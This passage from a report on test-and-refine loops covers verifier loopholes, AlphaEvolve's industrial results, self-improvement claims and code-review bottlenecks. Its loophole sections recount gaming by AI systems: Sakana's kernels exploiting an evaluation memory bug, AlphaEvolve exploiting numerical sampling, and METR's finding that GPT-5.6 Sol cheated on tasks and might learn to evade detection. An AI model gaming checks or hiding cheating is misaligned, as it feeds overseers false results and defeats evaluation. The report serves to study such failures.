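The repair adds one comparison and takes almost no computing time. The larger drawback is that scores from a corrected verifier can't be compared with published ones. Oved and colleagues kept the faulty verifier for this reason and explained the false results in an appendix. Someone also has to think of the missing condition, and it helps to ask how a candidate could raise its score by doing less of the work.

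### Kernels that were too fast

A CUDA kernel is a small program that runs on NVIDIA's graphics processors. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run, and a computer can time them automatically, so they suit a test-and-refine loop. On 20 February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented a system that writes them. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reports tests of the system on 250 neural-network operations from a benchmark called KernelBench. For 186 of them, the system produced kernels at least as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The median speed-up among these was 1.52 times, and some kernels ran at least 50 times as fast as PyTorch's. The verifier checked whether each kernel's output matched PyTorch's within a tolerance.

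Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer made code run 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch, but outsiders soon found they could not reproduce that speedup. According to an update in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana admitted within days that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. In a longer statement, reposted in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company credited readers who tested the kernels, apologised, and promised a revised paper.

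That revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports how much the loopholes inflated the average speed-up. On the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks, the average was 3.13 with all tasks included and 1.49 without the contaminated ones. Some false speed-ups were between 50 and 120, and a few that large can greatly raise an average. If three of 200 kernels have a false speed-up of 100 and the rest have a speed-up of 1, the average is about 2.5, while the median is still 1. The revised figures come from a new run with newer language models, so they don't show how many of the original 186 successes were real.

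A very large speed-up can be real. One operation with a claimed speed-up of at least 50 times was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which only rescales the rows of the other matrix. For an $n \times n$ matrix, this takes $n^2$ multiplications, whereas a general routine does about $n^3$. A kernel that uses this fact is faster, although much of its gain comes from a wasteful baseline.

The benchmark's developers also made changes. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common faults, including one that resembles Sakana's. In that fault, the evaluation code reads a kernel's output from memory that still holds the reference answer, so a kernel that computes nothing appears correct. Overwriting that memory before each test should close this gap with little overhead.

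The new version also gives a physical lower limit on run time. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes $2 \times 4096^3$, or about 137 billion, operations. An NVIDIA H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second in the number format used, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, and any faster claimed time must be false. This check doesn't require rerunning the kernel, but it misses a kernel that skips half the work and still takes longer than the limit.

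Some tasks were themselves faulty. One type asked for the mean of a softmax, a function that turns $n$ numbers into $n$ positive numbers that add up to 1. The mean is always $1/n$, so a program can return the right answer without reading its input. The lab repaired such tasks where it could and offered more varied random inputs. It also made many tasks larger, because starting a kernel took up much of the measured time. This made the timing more reliable, but the test for a simple operation called ReLU took about 530 times as long, going from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

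Sakana's replacement benchmark tests kernels on several input sizes and starting conditions and times them in more than one way. Compiling alone takes at least a minute per kernel, so the system first has language models check eight proposed kernels for errors and sends only the best four to the hardware test. The three checkers were right 73% to 82% of the time on sets of 30 kernels, half of which were faulty. This is too inaccurate for a final verdict but can work as a first filter, much like AlphaEvolve's early test stages.

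### Numerical loopholes in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues met similar trouble in their study of 67 mathematical problems. The first one they tried asks for a function $f$ with a total integral of 1 that makes the smallest value of

$$\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

as large as possible. Mathematicians had already proved that this value cannot exceed 0.411. The verifier estimated the integrals numerically, from the function's values at a limited number of points. Whenever the team let AlphaEvolve propose arbitrary functions, it eventually returned a highly irregular one with an impossibly high score.

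A loop can pass a test that only samples a function without completing the task, because the function can behave quite differently between the sampled points. For instance, if a function equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else, its estimated integral over an interval of length 1 is 1, but its true integral is 0.

The team's advice for a second attempt is to allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on pieces of a fixed width $h$. If the heights are $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the integral for a shift of $t = kh$ is exactly

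$$h\sum_i a_i\,a_{i+k},$$

and between two such shifts it changes along a straight line. If $1/h$ is a whole number, the smallest value must occur at one of these shifts, so the verifier can find it with a finite sum and no sampling. The price is a smaller search space. Smooth functions are available only as approximations, and good approximations can need many steps. For a related problem, AlphaEvolve's best function had 50,000.

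Rounding can also make the score wrong. For the uncertainty inequality, the score depends on the last point at which a function changes sign, and a small rounding error can hide a sign change. Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast verifier they call leaky, which used floating-point numbers, and a slower, more reliable one that used rational arithmetic, which stores each number as an exact fraction. Rational arithmetic is slow because the numerators and denominators tend to grow with every step. For a related bound on sphere packing, the team needed both extended precision and rational arithmetic to build a usable verifier.

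Exact arithmetic doesn't help with what happens between sampled points, however. One problem concerned the size of a polynomial $p$ on the unit circle in the complex plane, where every coefficient of $p$ is 1 or −1. AlphaEvolve's verifier sampled points on the circle, and the team rechecked the finished constructions with more points. Sampling can even give a proof here if we know how fast $p$ can change. For degree $n$, its rate of change on the circle is at most $n(n+1)/2$. With $K$ evenly spaced points, no place on the circle is further than $\pi/K$ from one of them, so the sampled minimum can be too high by at most

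$$\frac{\pi}{K}\cdot\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

For $n$ = 100, keeping this error below 0.1 takes about 160,000 points. (Typical values of $|p|$ are around 10.)

Interval arithmetic applies the same idea more generally. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and carries both through the calculation, so the true result must lie between the final limits. The limits can become too wide to be useful, and narrowing them takes more computation.

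Georgiev and colleagues did not close every gap in this way. For spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere with certain averaging properties, they accepted any arrangement with an error below $10^{-8}$. An error that small makes it plausible that an exact solution lies nearby, but doesn't prove that one exists. They suggest certifying these results in future work with Arb, a software library for interval-type arithmetic. For kissing numbers, they accepted overlaps below about $10^{-20}$, but could use a mathematical result to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

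### Three time horizons for one model

Loopholes can also make measurements of a model's ability unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some attempts, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software, and the estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

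| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly on three, fails honestly on three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, so these tasks would be longer than the horizon under the first rule, at it under the second, and shorter under the third.

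Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures probably underrates the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting them as successes clearly overrates it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Any cheating that METR missed would make even the lowest figure too high.

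METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, on the standard count, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

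Fixing the problem properly would mean closing the loopholes in the tasks and rerunning the affected attempts, which takes staff time and computing. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. But a drop in detected cheating would not prove that models cheat less, since METR warns that a future model with far fewer visible problems may have learned to avoid detection.

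### How common such failures are

Case reports can't show how often loops satisfy the test but not the task, because they rarely include the number of candidates or runs checked. Sakana reported "a number of cases". Georgiev and colleagues don't count how many of their 67 problems had loopholes, and METR's post gives no cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Oved and colleagues counted two runs in 40, but only for the extreme shortcut, with one method on one task.

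The known cases are not a random sample. People investigate a score that is four times the record, but a loophole worth 2% may never attract attention, and nobody has a reason to write a case report about a loop that worked as intended. To estimate how often loops satisfy the test but not the task, researchers would have to audit randomly chosen accepted candidates from many different loops, including those with unremarkable scores. The systematic error rates for unit tests and model judges are better evidence, but they apply only to particular benchmarks.

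### Choosing a repair

Held-out tests work well against candidates that fit the inputs used for selection, such as a kernel correct for only one input size. But when Oved and colleagues retested the best program from each run on new random workloads, the one-transaction schedule still passed, because the retest also didn't check for missing transactions. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which introduces a benchmark of programming tasks that are easy to cheat on, found that held-out tests improved the detection of cheating only minimally, while a language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Part of the reason may be that a failed test can't distinguish cheating from an honest mistake.

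A second verifier that uses a different method is unlikely to share a bug with the first. For a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues computed the total area with a geometry library and then checked it by sampling random points. Each additional correct digit takes about 100 times as many points, so sampling is better at catching large errors than small ones.

The total computing time for the second check depends on when it is run. If each check takes ten minutes, checking all 8,000 candidates from a set of 40 runs would take 1,333 hours. Checking only the candidates that beat the current record would take about 17 hours if there are 100 of them. Checking only the final winners takes even less time, but a run that went wrong early may then have wasted the rest of its budget. Checking each new record avoids most of this waste, although programs below the record can still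 carry the fault into later prompts.

Human review is slow, so it usually has to be limited to the best candidates. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab strongly recommends it for high-scoring kernels even after all the automatic checks, because new exploits keep appearing when developers fix the old ones. Reviewers also have to consider that a surprising result may be right. Georgiev and colleagues expected AlphaEvolve to confirm a boundary they had worked out for a problem about the roots of polynomials, but its results disagreed. When they read the polynomials it had produced, they found that they had overlooked the problem's condition that the roots must add up to zero. They corrected the boundary and conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

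## Results in industrial use and in the building of AI systems

Companies use test-and-refine loops on code they then deploy, so a result has to hold up outside the test that selected it. Google has published the most figures on such results, nearly all for AlphaEvolve.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

All the results in this table are Google's own measurements.

| Application | Verifier | Baseline | Result |
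|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs in data centres | Simulator, then measurements after deployment | Rule already in use | 0.7% of computing resources recovered |
| Matrix multiplication for Gemini | Timing on Google's chips | Rule designed by experts | 23% faster, 1% less training time |
| Attention code | Comparison on random inputs, then human review | Code optimised by a compiler | 32% faster |
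| Chip circuit | Circuit verification and chip designers | Highly optimised circuit | Unnecessary bits removed, saving not published |
| Encryption code | Timing, correctness and security tests | Library written by experts | 2.5 times as fast |
| Cache policy (May 2026) | Not described | Months of human work | Better policies in two days |
| Spanner database (May 2026) | Not described | Earlier rules | 20% less extra writing to storage |
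| Power-grid model (May 2026) | Not described | Same model before the changes | Feasible solutions up from 14% to over 88% |

The scheduling result has the strongest support. A machine in a data centre can run out of memory while half its processors are idle, and no further job can then use those processors. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve's rule scores each machine that could take a new job. If the job would use a share $c$ of the machine's free processors and a share $m$ of its free memory, the score is

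$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal and to more otherwise, so lopsided placements get low scores. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −2.5. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores −4.875, because the job would leave it with 56 gigabytes free but only 2 free processors.

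The rule only ranks machines that Google's scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't assign a job to an unsuitable machine. Before Google deployed the rule everywhere, Novikov and colleagues also tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used. They preferred it to a rule learned by a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug such a short formula.

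The saving in engineering time for the Gemini routine is less certain than the speed-up. Novikov and colleagues put the usual effort at several months in their technical paper but at weeks in their announcement. In both, they say that the loop needed days.

The chip result is weaker. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google built the change into an upcoming chip. But the software that later turns such designs into hardware had found the same improvement independently, so at most AlphaEvolve let engineers see it earlier.

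### A test with several layers

Risky applications such as encryption need a lot of checking. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) covers a form of encryption that lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. These calculations are slow, and a careless speed-up could make them insecure.

The verifier encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate program on them, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. It also rejected settings that would weaken the encryption below a standard level, and it ran long calculations to catch settings that make decryption fail. Only candidates that passed were scored for speed, on 100 of Google's chips. The loop also received measurements of where each program lost time.

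The running time of one central operation fell from 10 milliseconds to 4 within 24 hours. The largest single gain came from deleting an unnecessary conversion of numbers to another format. Two operations in a second encryption scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. A person still reviews the winning program before it goes into the library, because automatically proving that it does the same thing as the old one is an unsolved research problem.

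### The results of May 2026

A year after the first announcement, Novikov and colleagues reported a much longer list of uses. They did not describe the verifiers, so the figures are hard to judge. One result concerns cache rules, which decide what to drop from fast memory when it is full. Google says the work took two days instead of months, but not how much better the new rules are.

The database result is easier to interpret. Spanner regularly merges its files, which rewrites data. If it previously wrote 10 bytes to storage for each byte a user saved, a 20% cut would bring this to 8.

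For power grids, the task is to decide how much each power station should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading the lines. A neural network proposes a solution, and a computer can check whether it is feasible by putting the numbers into the equations. The share of infeasible proposals fell from 86% to under 12%, which reduces the need to correct proposals afterwards. But a feasible solution can still be expensive. Google also doesn't say that any grid operator uses the model.

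The list also includes Google Cloud customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its large models, and FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the original routes totalled only about 144,000 kilometres a year. These are selected successes in an announcement that also promotes a commercial service.

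### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic has asked successive Claude models to speed up a program that trains an AI model. The company reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

The task suits a test-and-refine loop because the verifier needs only a timed run and a correctness check, and every partial speed-up raises the score. Speed-ups also multiply, so six successive changes that each double the speed make a program 64 times as fast. The correctness check is as important as the timing, because a program could also halve its time by skipping half the training.

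A speed-up of 52 times is possible only if the original program leaves a lot of room for improvement. AlphaEvolve gained 23% on the Gemini routine, which experts had already done much to optimize. The rise from 3 to 52 times is evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of task, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic could speed up its production code by a similar factor.

### Searching for better model designs

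Besides making code faster, a loop can look for changes that make the resulting model better, but testing each candidate then requires training a model. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ASI-Evolve* for model designs, training data and learning algorithms. Their system adds to an evolutionary search a store of notes from research papers and a language model that turns the long logs of each experiment into a short report for later rounds.

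For model designs, the baseline was DeltaNet, a design by human researchers that processes long texts with less computation than standard attention. A full test of each candidate would have been far too expensive, so the team used stages:

1. A language model checked the code for violations of the design rules.
2. The system trained a small version with about 20 million parameters and scored it on ten benchmarks. A language model's opinion of the design also counted towards the score.
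3. Promising designs went to 340 million parameters.
4. The team trained five of them at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and added six held-out benchmarks.

Over 1,773 rounds, the system produced 1,350 candidates, and 105 of them beat DeltaNet in the third stage. Xu and colleagues report that the best design beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points in the final test, nearly three times the 0.34-point margin of Mamba2, a strong human design. That average includes both the benchmarks used for selection and the held-out ones, but the table separates the two groups.

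| Design | Gain over DeltaNet, benchmarks used for selection | Gain, held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 (human) | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 0.86 | −0.11 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| HierGateNet | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | −0.02 | 0.19 |

FusionGatedFIRNet, the overall winner, gained 1.52 points on the benchmarks that guided the search but only 0.25 on the held-out ones. The five designs averaged gains of 0.77 and 0.29 respectively. Such a gap is expected after picking the best of many noisy scores. One of the held-out tests seems to have only 120 questions, so one extra correct answer moves the held-out average by 0.14 points. Some of the improvement is probably real, since four of the five designs did better than DeltaNet on the held-out tests, but it is small.

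The search also didn't optimise for real running time. Xu and colleagues warn that the new designs may run slower than the best human ones, even when implemented efficiently.

### Data and learning algorithms

To improve training data, the system wrote rules for cleaning a 672-billion-token collection of academic text. The loop tested these rules without training a model. Instead, a language model compared 50 documents before and after cleaning and scored each pair from 1 to 10. The team trained full-sized models only to test the finished data. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned data averaged 44.13 points over 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.17 for one trained on the uncleaned data.

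Nearly 90% of that gain comes from four multiple-choice tests on which the original model scored close to chance. On MMLU, for example, which has four options per question, the score rose from 27.5% to 46.1%. Of the other 14 benchmark scores, seven rose, six fell and one stayed the same. The model may well have learned more facts from the cleaned data, but a jump from chance level can also mean that it has learned to handle multiple-choice questions.

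The third search was for a better version of GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier. In 300 rounds, ten candidates beat GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, and three of these improved results in every field tested on a 14-billion-parameter model. The best algorithm raised the score on AMC32, a set of competition problems, from 67.5% to 80%. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that the set has 40 problems and that the model solved five more of them. On 500 MATH problems, the gain was 3.6 points, or 18 problems.

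One of the winning algorithms compares each answer with every other answer in its group. It applies the function $\tanh$ to each difference in reward and averages the results. Xu and colleagues present this as an innovation, but with pass-or-fail rewards it is nearly the same as an existing method. If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of

$$\frac{6\tanh(1)}{7}\approx 0.65,$$

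and each failing one gets −0.22. These are 0.87 times the values 0.75 and −0.25 that Dr. GRPO gives, and the factor is the same for any number of passing answers. Any improvement over Dr. GRPO would have to come from the algorithm's other changes, such as randomly ignoring some of the most influential tokens.

The model designs also rely heavily on earlier work. Xu and colleagues classed only 10.1% of all designs as novel, and 6.6% of the 105 successful ones. Most of the others drew on the research notes or on the system's own earlier trials. In an interview quoted in New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, Xu says humans always propose the purpose of an experiment and its core ideas.

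### AI4AI-Bench

The ASI-Evolve results come from one system, after long searches on tasks that its own developers set up. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares many systems under fixed conditions. The benchmark uses ten research projects, each with a different kind of training algorithm. For each project, a coding agent had four hours on one powerful chip to improve the algorithm, and could run a quick approximate test any number of times. The agent's code then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator that the agent couldn't access scored the resulting model. The original algorithm was run and scored the same way.

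To average over ten different measures, the team put them all on one scale. A model that knows nothing scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. Above the baseline, the score is

$$0.1+0.9\times\frac{\text{improvement over the baseline}}{\text{distance from the baseline to the optimum}}.$$

One task is to remove weights from a language model while keeping its predictions accurate. Perplexity measures this accuracy and equals 1 for a model that predicts every word with certainty. The scale uses the logarithm of perplexity, so lowering perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 covers 30% of the distance to the optimum and scores 0.37.

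Six systems averaged 0.166 over 290 attempts. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's agent software, averaged 0.250, which is about a sixth of the way from the original algorithm to the optimum. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent made the algorithm worse.

Part of the low score comes from the scoring scale, because no language model can predict ordinary text with enough certainty to reach the optimum. Chi and colleagues didn't test human researchers, so the scores don't show whether the agents are better or worse than people. A loop would reject the 124 failures and keep the original algorithm, but each rejection could take 12 hours of training, while a circle checker takes seconds.

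Submissions that changed how the model learns, for example through its objective or its data, scored higher on average than those that changed only things such as settings, time budgets or the handling of saved models. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 122 were of the first kind and averaged 0.226, while the other 141 averaged 0.126. With more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. These are correlations, but they fit the pattern that Pelleriti and colleagues found in mathematical searches.

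### From faster parts to faster development

Speeding up one part of AI development has a limited effect on the whole. If a loop makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If half the work becomes ten times as fast, the whole becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole would be only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. The table includes the two speed-ups from Anthropic's training-code task.

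| Share of work affected | 3 times as fast | 10 times | 52 times | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 5.26 | 8.52 | 10.00 |

If a loop speeds up half the work, making that half 52 times as fast instead of 3 times as fast raises the overall speed-up only from 1.5 to 1.96 times. Extending the loop to more of the work would help more.

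AlphaEvolve's Gemini result fits this pattern. If making a routine 23% faster cuts training time by 1%, the formula implies that the routine took up about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would save at most that 5%. Gorantala and colleagues dealt with the same problem by scoring candidates on how long a whole operation took, so a gain in one part counted only if it made the operation faster.

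Setting up the loop is also part of the work that stays slow. Suppose engineers need three months to tune a program by hand. A loop that does it in two days looks about 45 times as fast, but if people first spend a month working out how to score candidates, the whole project is less than three times as fast. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* needed more than a month for this preparation.

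The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but researchers may run many more experiments once each one takes less effort. They could then learn more in the same time, which the formula doesn't count. On the other hand, if computing power is scarce, ideas that agents produce ten times as fast will have to wait for a free machine.

### What developers measure

Developers often publish the share of their code that AI writes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and later to 75%. Human developers review the AI-written code. Google also says that one complex code migration took a sixth as long as such work did a year earlier.

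The share of code written by AI overstates how much work AI does alone. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* summarises Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. By September 2026, AI wrote over 75% of the code at Google DeepMind, but only 11.9% of code changes involved very little human intervention. People directed or contributed to the other 88%.

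In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The company has found no sustained doubling in the speed of AI development. The two findings are compatible, because even if the 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, development would be only 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. This comparison is rough, since a share of the work isn't a share of the time, and Claude also helps with work that people lead.

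### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

A better model can help build the next one, which can help build the one after that. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, but the term covers two different cases. Suppose each improvement leads to another $r$ times as large. If $r$ is 0.5, a gain of 1% leads to further gains of 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2% including the first. Further progress then depends on new outside help. If $r$ is 1 or more, the gains don't shrink, and the process sustains itself.

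Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loops in AI development are not yet self-sustaining. Developers' recent statements can seem to contradict this. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August 2026, told the *Financial Times* in late November that progress in recursive self-improvement was behind the recent jump in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Another account of the interview, unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), says he credited it with part of Gemini's progress and did not quantify the effect.

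Kavukcuoglu had described the work itself in a DeepMind podcast earlier that month. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) reports that in some parts of the research process, AI agents now test hypotheses, build and train test models, and evaluate the results on their own. The agents control a share of the computing power set aside for Gemini, and Google wants to increase it. Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) notes that Google hasn't said how large that share is or which experiments it covers. It also reports that Kavukcuoglu thinks full recursive self-improvement is still far away. Tamindir explains that people still set the goals and decide which ideas to pursue.

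So Kavukcuoglu doesn't directly contradict Cunningham and colleagues. He claims that AI contributes to the next model, which requires only that $r$ is above zero, while their estimate concerns whether $r$ has reached 1. His claim is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, which Tamindir's article attributes to this way of working. However, models from one family can share most of their development, and more computing power could explain some of the progress. Mathur reports that Google's parent company expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure.

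Published experiments don't settle the question either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. It finds no proof yet that self-improvement reliably accelerates, and lists feedback quality and independent validation among the main constraints. To estimate $r$ for Gemini, outsiders would need to know how much faster each new model made the work on the next, with computing power held constant. Google has not published this measurement.

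## How far the advantage reaches where checking is slow, costly or disputed

The parts of AI development that people still do, such as deciding which ideas to pursue, are also hard for a program to score. Most work outside AI is hard to score in some way too. The table gives rough judgments of how six kinds of work rate on the five properties that Wei lists in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*.

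| Work | Agreed standard | Fast check | Many checks at once | Low noise | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary software | Partly | Tests only | Tests only | No | Partly |
| Laboratory biology | Yes | No | With robots | Partly | Yes |
| Open-ended research | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
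| Writing | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

Checking is limited in different ways in software, research and biology. Software tests are fast but cover only part of what matters. In research, experts disagree about what counts as good work. A biology experiment can give a clear result but take a day to do so.

### More code and the same reviewers

Unit tests don't show whether code will be easy to change next year or whether anyone needs it. Developers therefore also read each other's proposed changes, called pull requests, before deciding whether to merge them into the product.

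In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The changes had also become larger, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

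It is less certain how much of this came from AI, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with coworkers in the same month. Their preferred estimate is an increase of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, give average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is significant at the 5% level. The team thinks these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

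The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

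This is good evidence that careful human review didn't keep up with the output. It doesn't show how much review slowed the company, because the company avoided the bottleneck by changing the check. It also doesn't show that the new check is as good as the old one. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, but that measure doesn't capture security holes, outages or code that is hard to maintain.

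Open-source projects show a similar lack of review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people together with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, found that people reviewed those with traces of AI less often than the others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, so a minority of very productive accounts probably caused it.

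### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, from lines of code to published releases. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all types of tools combined, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

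Both studies find that pull requests at least doubled. The company in the first study measured success at that stage, so its figure doesn't show the further drop from pull requests to releases that Demirer and colleagues found.

Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, $X$, with human effort, $H$. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, the model gives an output of

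$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 X^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where the exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Doubling $X$ while $H$ stays the same raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of $X$ raises it by only 26%.

The model fits the data, but Demirer and colleagues didn't observe reviewers at work. They estimated the elasticity from the shrinking gains, so it measures how tight the human bottleneck is if there is one. The gains could also shrink for other reasons, such as AI tools tending to write longer code for the same job and releases coming some time after the code. The 180% rise in commits also includes agents that work on their own, while the 30% rise in releases excludes them because they can't publish releases. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140%, so most of the gap between commits and releases remains.

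Review is probably only one of the bottlenecks. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says that people also have to do some purely technical and mechanical tasks because AI isn't good at them. The last check on software is whether anyone uses it, and in four large app marketplaces the researchers saw more new apps overall but no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The new apps could be worse, or users could need longer to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

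### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI agents cope without the tests available in software. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model for data in tables could detect that new data differ from its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for language-model calls, and additional money for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

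The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The authors found the agents' early ideas reasonable and similar to their own. The problem was that the agents tested these ideas on small data sets that were hand-picked or artificial, and dropped them when the results were weak. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. These experiments were a poor verifier for a test-and-refine loop, because they could easily lead the agents to reject an idea that a larger test would have supported.

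The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both agents finished with more than half of the money for model calls unspent. They couldn't tell from a rejection which new direction would do better, and a long list of objections gave little indication of which were fatal.

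Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, so developers could use AI judges for training if that is true. But they also note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

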